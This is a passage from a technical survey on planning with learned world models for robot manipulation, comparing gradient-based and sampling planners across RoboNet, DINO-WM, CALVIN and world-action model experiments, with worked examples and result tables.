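Another approach keeps the planner away from regions where the derivatives are likely to be wrong, rather than correcting them. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) modeled the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty with every prediction, and accounted for that uncertainty when computing policy gradients. PETS (2018) replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks trained on resampled data, and planned with CEM. MOPO (2020) trained policies on fixed datasets and subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward.

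For a gradient-based planner, the penalised cost is

$$C_{\text{pen}}(a) = C(\bar x_H) + \kappa\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|x_H^{(i)} - \bar x_H\right\|^2,$$

where $x_H^{(i)}$ is the end point predicted by network $i$, $\bar x_H$ is the average of these predictions and $\kappa$ now stands for the weight of the penalty. The penalty is differentiable, so its gradient moves the plan toward actions on which the networks agree.

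For example, the three models that perfectly fitted the recording with $u = -x$ have the average $x' = 0.5x + 0.1u$. To move the state from 1 to 2, a planner using only this average chooses an input of 15, and the real system goes to 8.4. The variance of the three predictions is about $0.087(x+u)^2$, which is zero on the recorded data and grows as the input moves away from $-x$. With $\kappa = 1$ the planner chooses 0.66 and the real system goes to 1.23, which is short of the goal but closer than the 0.4 that the recorded controller would have reached. A larger $\kappa$ brings the input closer to −1, which the recorded controller would have chosen, so a cautious planner can do little more than imitate that controller.

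The penalty works here because the three models happen to differ. If all of them had learned to ignore the input, the variance of their predictions would be zero for every action. Networks with the same architecture and data often share such errors, and a gradient search can find actions where they are all wrong in the same way. In latent models, separately trained encoders use different coordinates, so the networks must share one encoder for their predictions to be comparable, and the penalty then does not reflect errors in whatever that encoder leaves out.

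An ensemble needs more computation and memory as networks are added, and the gains were slight in the VP2 tests and in Allen and colleagues' wing design. Averaging gradients probably improved the wing because gradient errors that differ between networks partly cancel.

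## What experiments on RoboNet show

Most of the planner comparisons so far were run in simulation, but RoboNet provides evidence from real robot arms. Dasari, Ebert and colleagues (2019) assembled RoboNet to test whether a video model could learn from many robots at once and then adapt to a new one with little extra data. They and several later groups used models trained on the dataset to plan the actions of physical robots.

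### What the dataset contains

RoboNet has about 162,000 trajectories and 15 million video frames from seven robots at four institutions, with 113 camera configurations. The robots contributed very unequal shares:

| Robot | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| Sawyer | 68,000 |
| Google robot | 56,000 |
| Baxter | 18,000 |
| Franka | 7,900 |
| WidowX | 5,000 |
| Fetch | 5,000 |
| Kuka | 1,800 |

The Google recordings come from *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, the source of the pixel-motion model described earlier.

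Most of the robots share an action format, which consists of a change in the gripper's position along three axes, a rotation about the vertical axis, and a command to open or close the gripper. The position changes are measured relative to the robot's base, and the cameras are uncalibrated. The same command can therefore move the gripper to the left in one video and toward the viewer in another, and the model has to infer the direction from the context frames.

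The robots mostly chose their actions at random. Random movements seldom grasp anything, so in part of the data the gripper closed automatically whenever it came close to the table. Choosing actions at random keeps their effects separate from those of the state. However, the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that such data contain little task structure, so a model can learn from them how objects move but not which outcomes are useful.

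### Visual foresight

Dasari and colleagues planned with visual foresight, a method that predicts a video for each candidate plan and picks the plan that is predicted to best move an object to its target. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, first used it to push unfamiliar objects with a real arm. They trained their model on 50,000 pushes by ten robots. A user clicked a point on an object and the place where it should go, and CEM searched for a push that would move it there.

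Finn and Levine replanned about every 200 milliseconds. To do this, they looked only three steps ahead, kept the command constant over those steps, and scored just 20 candidates per decision after a larger initial search. On average, the chosen point began 5.1 pixels from its goal in images 64 pixels wide, and planning left it 2.5 pixels away. The final distance was 4.1 pixels with random actions and 3.2 pixels with the best simple rule, which moved the gripper in the direction of the goal.

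The method failed when the arm covered the object. The tracked point then shifted onto the arm, and the planner moved the arm instead of the object to the goal. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) let the model copy pixels from an earlier frame, so that an object could reappear once the arm had passed. It also added a second network, trained to find the object again in each new camera image.

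On 30-centimetre pushes, the robot succeeded in 66 per cent of trials with that second network, 45 per cent with a standard tracker, and 20 per cent when the planner relied on the video model's own prediction of where the object had gone. On 15-centimetre pushes, all three versions succeeded 83 per cent of the time. In a test of 16 pushing, grasping and cloth-folding tasks, visual foresight succeeded in 75 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a scripted movement that grasped the object and carried it to the goal.

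Ebert and colleagues preferred CEM because it makes it easy to keep actions within the range the model saw in training. Their planner rejects any sample outside that range. This is a reasonable precaution against model exploitation, but a gradient-based planner can also clip its actions to the same range. Clipping is the weaker safeguard, because a long gradient search may still combine permitted actions into a sequence unlike any in the data.

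### The planner in the RoboNet experiments

The planning cost in RoboNet comes from predicted pixel motion. Let $\hat P_t(d)$ be the predicted probability that the chosen point is at pixel $d$ after $t$ steps. At the start, all the probability is on the pixel that the user selected. The model predicts a motion field $\hat F_t$, which moves the image and the probabilities together:

$$\hat P_{t+1} = \hat F_t \diamond \hat P_t, \qquad C = \sum_{t=1}^{15}\sum_d \hat P_t(d)\,\|d-d_g\|.$$

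Here $\diamond$ stands for moving values along the field, and $d_g$ is the goal pixel. The cost $C$ is the expected distance to the goal, summed over the plan.

Suppose one plan leaves the point 10 pixels from the goal with probability 0.8 and 8 pixels from it with probability 0.2. The cost, which is the expected distance, is 9.6 pixels. A slightly better push that raises the probability of the 8-pixel outcome to 0.3 lowers the cost to 9.4. The cost therefore responds to small improvements, but pixel error often does not.

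MPPI plans in three rounds, each with 600 action sequences that are 15 actions long and smoothed over time, and the robot replans after every action. Dasari and colleagues used the video model's own prediction to locate the object for the next decision, the option that had done worst on Ebert and colleagues' long pushes. Some of the failures on RoboNet may therefore come from losing track of the object.

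The planner used no gradients, although the model was differentiable. Dasari and colleagues had trained the network by backpropagation, and the operation that moves pixels interpolates smoothly between neighbouring positions. The same software could have computed the derivative of $C$ with respect to every movement in the plan. Only the gripper command would have needed separate treatment, because it has just two values, open and close.

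### How many gradient steps the same budget would buy

Three rounds of 600 candidates make 1,800 rollouts per decision, or 27,000 one-step predictions. If a gradient takes as much computation as three rollouts, as Cai and colleagues assume, the same budget pays for 600 gradient evaluations. A planner could improve 18 starting plans by 33 steps each and then score the results:

$$18\,(33\times 3 + 1) = 1{,}800.$$

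A plan of 15 actions, with the usual five numbers per action, has 60 continuous numbers and 15 gripper commands. If steps are short enough that the cost is nearly linear, the best of 600 random changes to the continuous numbers lowers the cost about 40 per cent as much as a gradient step of the same length. MPPI may do better than this figure suggests because it averages many samples and because smoothing restricts the search to fewer directions. Gradient descent may get no useful signal until the gripper reaches the object.

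Even with equal computation, the gradient planner would take longer than MPPI. MPPI can evaluate all the candidates in a round together, so it needs only 45 model steps in sequence, while the gradient planner would need about 1,000 forward and backward steps in sequence. This delay matters less on RoboNet's robots than elsewhere, because most of them stop after each action and wait for the next command.

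### New cameras, robots and grippers

Dasari and colleagues first tested new camera positions with a robot that the model already knew. They compared a model trained on 90 viewpoints with one trained on a single viewpoint, using the same five tasks. The table gives the average final distance between object and goal, with standard errors:

| Training data | Familiar view | New view |
|---|---|---|
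| One viewpoint | 14.8 ± 3.8 cm | 23.2 ± 2.6 cm |
| 90 viewpoints | 9.0 ± 2.2 cm | 16.2 ± 2.9 cm |

Varied data helped with both views, though five tasks give only a rough estimate of how much. In a new setting with a different background, the model trained on 90 viewpoints missed by 14.4 centimetres. That is a large error compared with the limit of about 7.5 centimetres that Ebert and colleagues had set for a successful push.

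The harder test used robots missing from the pretraining data. Dasari and colleagues pretrained a model on the other robots, fine-tuned it on 300 to 400 random trajectories from the new one, and compared it with models trained only on the new robot. The number of trajectories from the test robot is in brackets:

| Test robot | No pretraining, little data | No pretraining, more data | Pretrained on RoboNet | Pretrained on Sawyer only |
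|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuka | 10% (400) | 30% (1,800) | 40% (400) | – |
| Franka | 20% (400) | 35% (8,000) | 40% (400) | – |
| Baxter | 33% (300) | – | 58% (300) | 83% (300) |

With equal amounts of local data, pretraining doubled the success rate on the Franka and quadrupled it on the Kuka. The pretrained models also matched or beat models without pretraining that had 4.5 times as much data from the Kuka and 20 times as much from the Franka. The difference in the Franka comparison was slight, at 40 per cent against 35. The paper doesn't give the number of trials for these tests, but if there were 20 on the Franka, that is a difference of one success.

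Dasari and colleagues lacked the computing power to pretrain on all of RoboNet for the Kuka and Franka tests, so they left out the Google and Fetch recordings and used only about 60 per cent of the dataset.

On the Baxter, pretraining on the Sawyer alone worked much better than pretraining on all the other robots. The result was similar on a Sawyer arm with an unfamiliar gripper, tested over ten trials per model. After fine-tuning, the average miss was 9.8 centimetres with Sawyer pretraining, 14.7 with all of RoboNet and 17 with no pretraining. Pretraining on more varied data can make a model worse at controlling a particular robot.

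### Underfitting, simple tasks and human judges

Dasari and colleagues attribute the Baxter result to underfitting, meaning their models were too small to learn the whole dataset. Errors on training and test videos were similar, and both stopped falling while the predictions were still poor. The models that controlled the robots had between 5 and 75 million parameters. In a separate test on Sawyer videos, increasing a model from 200 to 500 million parameters reduced the average pixel error from 0.104 to 0.085.

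Underfitting is a plausible explanation, but the robot tests don't rule out another. The Baxter looks more like the Sawyer than like the other arms, so Sawyer pretraining might have performed better even with a model large enough to fit all the data. Repeating the Baxter test with larger models would distinguish the two explanations.

The tasks were simple, mostly pushing an object or picking it up and placing it elsewhere. A person judged whether the object mostly covered its target and measured the remaining distance with a tape measure. Dasari and colleagues warn against comparing success rates between experiments, because the difficulty and the operator changed.

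An inverse model, which predicts the action that leads from the current image to a goal image, moved the gripper to its goal in 13 of 15 trials. It did poorly when it had to move objects, probably because it chooses one action at a time. This result supports planning several steps ahead. But no experiment in the RoboNet paper varies the planner, so the results can support learned models and pretraining but not one search method over another.

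### Larger models in new laboratories

Later groups largely overcame the underfitting. *Greedy Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Large-Scale Video Prediction* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2021) introduced GHVAE, a model with 599 million parameters, trained one part at a time so that it would fit in memory. GHVAE still underfitted RoboNet slightly. *FitVid* (Babaeizadeh, Levine and colleagues, 2021) obtained better predictions with 302 million parameters, and a larger version began to overfit. *MaskViT* (Gupta, Tian and colleagues, 2022) aimed for speed by compressing each frame into 256 discrete codes and predicting many of them at once.

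All three groups also planned on real robots. Wu and colleagues used random shooting, which samples plans once and takes the best, and the other two used CEM:

| Robot and task | Model | Training data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, wiping a plate | GHVAE | RoboNet and 5,000 local videos | 90% |
| | SVG' | same | 50% |
| Franka, sweeping into a dustpan | GHVAE | RoboNet and 5,000 local videos | 85% |
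| | SVG' | same | 50% |
| Franka, pushing | random actions | – | 28% |
| | FitVid | RoboNet | 17% |
| | FitVid | RoboNet and Wu and colleagues' videos | 56% |
| | FitVid | same, with image augmentation | 78% |
| Sawyer, pushing | random actions | – | 3% |
| | MaskViT | RoboNet | 3% |
| | MaskViT | RoboNet, then 120,000 local frames | 53% |
| | MaskViT | RoboNet and local frames together | 60% |

The GHVAE results are the best evidence here that a better model improves control, because the planner, the data and the tasks stayed the same. Over 20 trials per task, GHVAE succeeded eight more times than SVG' at wiping and seven more times at sweeping. The planner used a very basic search that sampled 140 ten-step plans, executed the best part of the best plan and repeated this for up to 50 steps. Each decision took 1,400 one-step predictions, about a twentieth as many as Dasari and colleagues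 used. Each trial began with the gripper above the tool it had to pick up, which made a useful plan easier to find by chance.

The other results show that a model can fail badly in an unfamiliar laboratory. FitVid had the best prediction scores on RoboNet, yet without data from a similar setting it did no better than random actions. (Its percentages are consistent with 18 trials per condition, which would make 17 and 28 per cent three and five successes.) MaskViT succeeded once in 30 trials after training on RoboNet alone, even though the Sawyer is the most common robot in the dataset. Gupta and colleagues found that this version could not reproduce the new scene or predict plausible arm movements. Training on the same type of arm is evidently not enough if the camera, lighting and background all change.

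These later experiments provide less evidence of how much RoboNet itself contributed. Wu and colleagues report that models trained only on the 5,000 local videos generalised poorly to new objects, but give no success rates for them. The FitVid and MaskViT tests include no model trained on local data alone. The Kuka, Franka and Baxter tests remain the best source of numbers on the benefit of pretraining.

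### RoboNet as a prediction benchmark

Much of the later work on RoboNet evaluates video prediction without planning. In the usual test, a model predicts the next ten frames from two frames and ten future actions, and its predictions are compared with 256 held-out videos. The FVD score (lower is better) was 123.2 for SVG', 95.2 for GHVAE and 62.5 for FitVid. MaskViT scored 133.5, mainly because compressing and restoring the frames makes them flicker. Compressing and restoring the real frames, without any prediction, gave an FVD of 121.

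FitVid's failure on the Franka is less surprising given how researchers choose the test videos. RoboNet has no official test set, so Wu et al. and Babaeizadeh et al. picked 256 videos at random. Most of these probably show robots, cameras and rooms that also appear in the training data, so a good score is weak evidence that a model will predict well in a new laboratory. To compute image-similarity scores, researchers also generate 100 predictions per video and keep the one closest to the real future. A planner can't do this, because it doesn't know the real future when it chooses an action.

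*Continual Predictive Learning from Videos* (2022) comes closer to a test of transfer, because it trains a model on data from Berkeley, Google, Penn and Stanford in turn, but it evaluates only the predicted images. *PredBench* (2024) includes RoboNet in a comparison of video models and uses the same 256 test videos. *iVideoGPT* (2024) reports both prediction on RoboNet and planning, but it plans in VP2's simulated tasks, with models trained on that benchmark's own data. Its average success on those tasks was close to that of SVG', the strongest earlier model. None of these results show how well planning works with a model trained on RoboNet.

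### The missing gradient experiment

Every planner described in this section relied on sampling. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists gradient descent and the Levenberg–Marquardt method, along with CEM, as ways to optimise a video plan, but a search of arXiv found no study that applies either of the first two to a model trained on RoboNet. It also found no new planning experiment on the dataset since mid-2025. A single search can miss papers, especially those that use RoboNet only for pretraining.

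Gradient-based planning would also be awkward with some of these models. MaskViT predicts discrete codes, so a small change in an action usually changes no code, and the derivative is zero. A planner could use weighted mixtures of codes instead, but the network has never trained on them. GHVAE and FitVid have continuous outputs, but Wu and colleagues planned with pixel error, which often gives no useful gradient. The original RoboNet model uses an expected-distance cost, which makes it a better candidate for gradient-based planning than most of its successors.

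An experiment to settle the matter would hold the model fixed and change only the planner:

1. Pretrain a model that predicts pixel motion on RoboNet without the test robot, fine-tune it on a few hundred local trajectories and then freeze it.
2. Give every planner the same starting positions, goals, cost, action limits and 15-step horizon, and use a reliable tracker to locate the object.
3. Compare MPPI with 1,800 rollouts, gradient descent from 18 starting plans, and a hybrid that spends half the budget on MPPI and the rest on improving its best plans.
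4. Let sampling choose the gripper commands in all three planners, so that gradients adjust only the movements.
5. Tune each planner on separate tasks with the same number of trials.
6. Repeat the comparison with equal planning time instead of equal computation.
7. Run the planners in random order, and measure the final distance by camera or by a person who doesn't know which planner was in use.

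The experiment would need far more trials than those above. Each planner would need about 170 independent trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 40 to 55 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. Measuring distance as well as success, and giving all the planners the same tasks, could reduce that number.

Researchers could do part of the work without a robot by running all three planners from recorded RoboNet images and comparing the predicted costs of their final plans. Robot trials would hardly be worth the effort unless gradients lowered the predicted cost below what MPPI reaches. The trials would then show whether the object also ends closer to its goal or whether the lower cost only reflects errors in the model.

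## What experiments on other robot manipulation data show

No published RoboNet experiment compares gradient descent with sampling using the same model, but experiments on other manipulation data do. One of them includes recordings of a real arm, although no robot carried out the plans. Some physical robots have used gradient-based planning, with models that track particles instead of pixels. Robots that plan with recent image models have used CEM, a sampling method. Another family of models generates actions directly instead of searching for them.

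### Soft objects as particles

DPI-Nets (2019) is an early example of gradient planning on a physical robot. It uses a graph network simulator that represents an object as particles. The planner adjusts the robot's movements by gradient descent to bring the predicted shape closer to the target, and replans as the object changes. The tests covered fluids and soft foam, in simulation and on a real robot. Gradient descent can also estimate properties that aren't visible, such as stiffness, by adjusting them until the predictions match what happened. RoboCraft (2022) learned a similar model of dough from about ten minutes of real robot interaction, and a robot used the model to press dough into letters.

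Success with foam shows that the model's derivatives were good enough for that task, but not that sampling would have done worse. The particles themselves probably helped, because they give the planner a cost with a useful slope. A common choice is the Chamfer distance, which matches every point in one set to the nearest point in the other:

$$D(P,G) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{g\in G}\|p-g\| + \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\min_{p\in P}\|g-p\|,$$

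where $P$ is the set of predicted particles and $G$ the target set. Take a short rope with particles at 0 and 1 and a target at 2 and 3. The distance is 3, and moving the rope 0.1 to the right lowers it to 2.8. The error between two pictures of the rope would not change until the pictures overlapped. Shaping dough may also take only a few squeezes, so the gradient passes through few model steps.

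The robot has to estimate the particles' positions from camera images, which is difficult when the gripper hides part of the object.

A latent model can gain some of the advantage of explicit states if it learns from physical measurements. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* adds a training loss for predicting the measured physical state from two successive latent states. Planning succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Push-T and 85 per cent on a two-joint arm, compared with 83 and 63 per cent for a model trained only to recover actions. Each figure is an average over three trained models on 50 simulated problems. The robot needs the measurements only during training. All the planning used CEM, so the gain comes from a better model, and the effect of the added loss on gradient planning is unknown.

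### Gradient descent and CEM on DINO-WM

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, introduced the image model that many later planner comparisons use. They trained it on six simulated tasks. The Push-T data were 18,500 trajectories, made by replaying demonstrations with various amounts of noise. On three of the tasks they compared planners on 50 problems each, with the following success rates in per cent:

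| Planner | Maze | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no replanning | 22 | 28 | – |
| CEM, no replanning | 80 | 86 | 74 |
| CEM with replanning | 98 | 90 | 96 |

With the same model, CEM solved 43 Push-T problems and gradient descent solved 14. The model was good enough for planning, so the gradient search caused most of the failures.

Later groups got better results from gradient descent with similar models. Without replanning, Ziakas and colleagues reached 32 per cent on Push-T, and Wang, Bounou and colleagues reached 56. The step size, the number of steps and the starting plan may explain much of this spread, so a single low score for gradient descent is weak evidence against the approach. Zhou and colleagues suggested that regularising the model or the planning cost might help. Agrawal and colleagues later supported regularising the model with results from adversarial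 training in simulation.

The choice of image features mattered almost as much as the choice of planner. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the grid of patch features with one vector for the whole image, CEM's success rate on Push-T fell from 90 to 44 per cent. The amount of data mattered even more. In a separate test, the success rate rose from 8 per cent with 200 training trajectories to 72 per cent with 5,000 and 92 per cent with all 18,500. On blocks with shapes missing from the training data, the success rate was 34 per cent.

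DINO-WM also handles rope and granular material, which others model with particles. It learned each task from 1,000 trajectories of random actions and planned from images alone. The final Chamfer distance was 0.41 for rope and 0.26 for granular material, compared with 1.11 and 0.37 for the best of three other world models. These are averages over only ten problems per task. All planning on these two tasks used CEM, and it was slow. A search with 10 rounds of 100 candidates took 53 seconds.

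### Four planners on the same image models

Terver and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They tested plain gradient descent, Adam, CEM and a planner built on Nevergrad, a software library that selects a gradient-free search method automatically. They averaged the results over the models in their study. CEM with squared latent distance did best overall, but the ranking depended on the task:

| Test | What the planner has to do | Gradient-based planners |
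|---|---|---|
| Metaworld | Reach a point with a simulated arm, in one task around a wall | Adam did best of all; gradient descent was close to CEM |
| Robocasa | Reach or place an object in a simulated kitchen | Reasonably good |
| DROID-style recordings | Recover the recorded movements of a real Franka arm | Much worse than sampling |
| Push-T, Wall and maze | Push a block or get around walls | Very poor |

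The Metaworld result is the best evidence here for gradient-based planning, and it comes from tasks in which the arm only has to reach a position. The planning objective usually decreases as the arm approaches the goal, so gradient descent works. Gradient descent got stuck on Push-T and in the mazes, where a good plan may have to move away from the goal first.

The results on real recordings need more careful interpretation because the test penalises plans that reach the goal in a different way from the recording. Terver and colleagues trained the models on DROID and filmed 16 videos of a Franka arm in their own laboratory. They gave the planner a starting image and a later image as its goal. Without running the plans on a robot, they measured the absolute difference between the planned actions and the recorded ones. If the recorded gripper moved 2 centimetres left and then 2 forward, a plan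 with these movements in reverse order would end in the same place but have a total error of 8 centimetres. A gradient planner that often found such alternatives would therefore appear worse than it was.

Gradient-based planning did reasonably well in Robocasa with models that were also trained on DROID. The two tests differ in their images, tasks and measures of success, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Terver and colleagues attribute the poor results on real recordings to the complexity of real manipulation, which can give the planning cost many local minima. That is plausible, but running plans from both kinds of planner on the arm would be a more direct test.

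Planning can also fail because the model misjudges plans, and a better search may not fix that. *Search or Scoring?* examined 68 Metaworld cases in which the plan that CEM rated best failed the task. In every case the real outcome was worse than the model had predicted, by a median factor of 2.3, and the model also underrated the expert's actions. The same errors could lead gradient descent on the same cost to the wrong plan.

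### What real recordings require of a model

Models planned best on the DROID-style recordings when trained on rollouts of up to six steps, while two steps were enough in simulation. Larger encoders and deeper predictors also helped on the recordings, but not on the simulated tasks with simpler images. The Nevergrad planner matched CEM on both DROID and Robocasa without any tuning, which makes it a practical choice for a new robot.

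Terver and colleagues explain the benefit of longer rollouts with a bound on the prediction error. Let $\delta$ be the largest error that the model makes in one step from a real latent state, and let $\Lambda$ be the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two latent states. After $H$ steps the error $\epsilon_H$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_H \le \delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H-1}{\Lambda-1}$$

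when $\Lambda$ is not 1. Suppose that short training gives $\delta = 0.01$ and $\Lambda = 1.5$, and that longer training makes single steps worse, with $\delta = 0.02$, but lowers $\Lambda$ to 1.1. After two steps the first model has the lower bound, 0.025 against 0.042. After six steps the second does, 0.15 against 0.21.

The derivative of the last latent state with respect to the first predicted one can be as large as $\Lambda^{H-1}$, so a lower $\Lambda$ also makes exploding gradients less likely. Terver and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that longer training lowers $\Lambda$. They also used CEM to choose the rollout length, so the best length for a gradient-based planner could be different.

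### Real robots that plan by sampling

Meta trained V-JEPA 2-AC (2025), a model of this type, on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. Meta then used it on physical Franka arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, without collecting training data there. Its CEM planner plans only a short way ahead, so a longer task needs a series of intermediate goal images. Terver and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2-AC did better at moving objects than Octo, a policy trained to turn images and instructions into actions.

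Hu and colleagues kept CEM but changed both the model's training and the planning cost. A latent-distance cost compares the goal with one predicted outcome. When an action can lead to several outcomes, a model trained on squared error predicts their average, which may never occur.

Suppose the goal is at 3. Plan A ends at 3 or −3 with equal probability, and plan B always ends near 1. The average outcome of plan A is 0, so its squared distance to the goal is 9, compared with 4 for plan B. Latent distance therefore favours plan B, which never reaches the goal. If each outcome has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability density at the goal is about 0.4 for plan A and 0.0003 for plan B. An objective based on likelihood therefore favours plan A, which reaches the goal half the time.

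Their cost is the restoration error described earlier, which measures how well the denoising model recovers a noisy copy of the latent goal $g$ under a plan $a$:

$$C(a) = \sum_\tau w_\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left\|f(g_\tau, \tau, a) - g\right\|^2,$$

where $g_\tau$ is the goal with noise level $\tau$, $f$ is the model, $w_\tau$ is a weight and the average is over random noise. With suitable weights and all noise levels included, this sum gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the goal. In practice the planner uses only a few levels. At the highest level the noisy goal contains no information, so the model returns the average outcome and the cost becomes ordinary latent distance.

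A simulation reproduces the example with a wall that has two doors. One door, chosen at random, is locked, and the camera image does not show which. Out of 50 problems, planning with the likelihood cost solved 86 per cent, planning with latent distance and the same model solved 42 per cent, and a DINO-WM planner solved 38 per cent. When the same door was always open, the likelihood cost and latent distance did equally well.

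### Results in CALVIN

Hu and colleagues' tests on 1,011 short tasks in one simulated table-top scene in CALVIN separate the effect of the model from that of the cost function. All the models had the same frozen image encoder, data and training budget. Each plan came from a CEM search with three rounds of 96 candidates.

| Model's training | Planning cost | Goal | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | Latent distance | Image | 27 |
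| Removing noise | Latent distance | Image | 32 |
| Removing noise | Likelihood | Image | 46 |
| Removing noise | Likelihood | Instruction | 52 |
| Direct prediction, up to 2 seconds ahead | Latent distance | Image | 31 |
| Removing noise, up to 2 seconds ahead | Likelihood | Image | 57 |
| Removing noise, up to 2 seconds ahead | Likelihood | Instruction | 63 |

The first three rows show that the new training added 5 points and the new cost function added another 14. The cost function helped most where the model's sampled futures disagreed most, as the two-door example would suggest. It added 22 points on the third of the tasks with the most disagreement and 4 points on the third with the least.

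When the task is given as an instruction, the same network generates a latent goal from the text, and the planner uses it in place of an encoded image. These goals worked better than real goal images. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a generated goal is a state the model predicts is reachable, while a photograph also includes details that the planner can't control.

Grasping remained difficult. With the likelihood cost and the shorter training horizon, the robot completed 69 per cent of the tasks that needed no grasp and 28 per cent of those that needed one. With only the fixed camera, it completed 3 per cent of the grasping tasks, so most of its success at grasping depended on a second camera mounted on the gripper.

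The training horizon also limited how far ahead the cost was useful. Hu and colleagues compared the recorded first action with a grid of alternatives. The model trained on predictions up to half a second ahead ranked the recorded action near the top when the goal was half a second away, but no better than chance when the goal was two seconds away. The model trained on predictions up to two seconds ahead ranked it near the top at both distances. At a distance where the cost does not distinguish good actions from bad ones, its gradient would not help either.

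### Results on a real arm

For the robot test, Hu and colleagues trained their model on 29,500 DROID episodes and then on 200 trajectories from a small six-joint arm. They trained a direct-prediction model on the same data for comparison and ran 20 trials per task. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Task | Latent distance, goal image | Likelihood, goal image | Likelihood, typed instruction |
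|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Push | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Drawer | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| Button | 45 | 75 | 90 |
| Pick up | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| All five tasks | 60 | 85 | 94 |

The 25-point advantage with goal images is too large to be due to chance, and every task contributed to it. It combines the effects of the model and the cost function, because the robot trials did not include the denoising model with latent distance. In another test, an operator typed four instructions in sequence, and the arm completed all four in 11 of 15 attempts. Each planning decision took 1.2 seconds.

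These are strong results for planning with a learned model, but they don't show whether gradients help, since every planner in the comparison used CEM. Differentiating the likelihood cost would be interesting because the model predicts a frame several steps ahead in one pass, so the gradient would not pass through a chain of state Jacobians. The gradient could still be misleading for other reasons, and an experiment would have to compare gradient-based planning with CEM on the same trained model.

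The likelihood cost also makes sampling faster, which weakens one of the usual reasons for using gradients. On Push-T, the new planner solved 90 per cent of 50 problems in 50 minutes, while DINO-WM's planner, which rolls out every candidate, solved 92 per cent in 7.7 hours on the same type of GPU.

### World-action models

World-action models learn to generate both future video and the robot's actions, usually from demonstrations. The robot executes the generated actions, then the model observes the result and generates more. The model does not try alternatives or minimise a planning objective, so it needs neither CEM nor gradient descent on the plan.

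In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a model that can generate video and actions in different orders. They started from a general video generator with 5 billion parameters and trained it further, without action labels, on what they report as about 14,600 hours of recordings of robots and people. They then added a 2-billion-parameter network that produces the actions, and trained both networks on demonstrations.

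They tested four versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The averages below cover four groups of tasks and three random seeds:

| What the model generates | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Video first, then actions that depend on it | 98.6 |
| Video and actions together | 97.6 |
| Video and actions separately | 98.0 |
| Actions first, then video that depends on them | 96.8 |

In the last two versions, the generated video cannot influence the actions that go with it. These versions did almost as well as the others, so high success on LIBERO does not show that a robot benefits from predicting the future before it acts. OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns images and instructions into actions, scores 97.1 per cent on the same benchmark. The tasks may be too easy to show differences between the methods.

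Training on video first appears to matter much more. On the longest LIBERO tasks, the version trained this way succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent when Yu and colleagues started from the original video generator. The video-first version was also changed so that it could not use later frames to predict earlier ones, which may account for part of the gap.

On a real robot with two Franka arms, the video-first version toasted bread in 92 per cent of trials, finished the last layer of a small Rubik's cube in 90 per cent and sorted cups in 94 per cent. The version that generates both together had almost the same average. The percentages are consistent with 50 trials each for the first two tasks and 36 for the third. These tasks are far more complex than the single pushes and grasps in most planning experiments, but the models learned from demonstrations of the same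 tasks. A separate project with the same name, *OpenWAM* (2026), reports consistently strong results on robots with one arm, two arms and dexterous hands.

### What their success means for planning

World-action models show that a planner is not always necessary. If the training data already contain the required behaviour, generating it can be easier than searching for it. But Yu and colleagues' video-first model averaged 10.5 per cent success on four LIBERO tasks that it had not trained on, compared with 93 per cent after training on each task. For a new task, a planner with an accurate model would in principle need only a new goal, though none of the planning experiments above included tasks this complex.

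Part of a world-action model can transfer more easily. Yu and colleagues trained inverse models, which infer actions from predicted video, and kept them fixed while adapting only the video generator to each new task. A "local" inverse model sees the current image, the robot's position and the predicted video. A "full" one also sees the instruction and earlier observations. Some trained on demonstrations alone, and others also trained on different actions executed from the same simulator states. The success rates in per cent were:

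| Inverse model | Training data | Familiar tasks | Four new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Demonstrations | 97.8 | 44.5 |
| Full | Demonstrations and other actions | 92.2 | 47.0 |
| Local | Demonstrations | 25.8 | 21.5 |
| Local | Demonstrations and other actions | 94.4 | 84.0 |

The full model could predict the usual action from the instruction and history, but this approach worked less well on new tasks. The local model had to infer which movement would produce the predicted change, and it did not learn this from demonstrations alone.

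The same extra data improved a forward model, which predicts video from given actions, as a planner requires. Yu and colleagues executed 16 action sequences from each of 160 simulated situations and checked whether each prediction was closest to the actual outcome of its own action sequence. The model trained on demonstrations matched 21.1 per cent of its predictions correctly and a model trained on the alternative actions matched 71.3 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing. A planner using the demonstration-trained model would often confuse the consequences of different plans, whatever its search method.

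Planning can also improve the actions that a world-action model generates. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford, added CEM and a separate learned world model to a world-action model on a simulated task that requires inserting a block precisely. Success rose from 34 to 48 per cent. Replacing the learned world model with the true dynamics nearly doubled the original rate, so errors in the learned model caused some of the remaining failures. A gradient-based planner could start from the same generated actions, as Dream-MPC does with the output of a policy, but it would have to match CEM's 48 per cent on this task.
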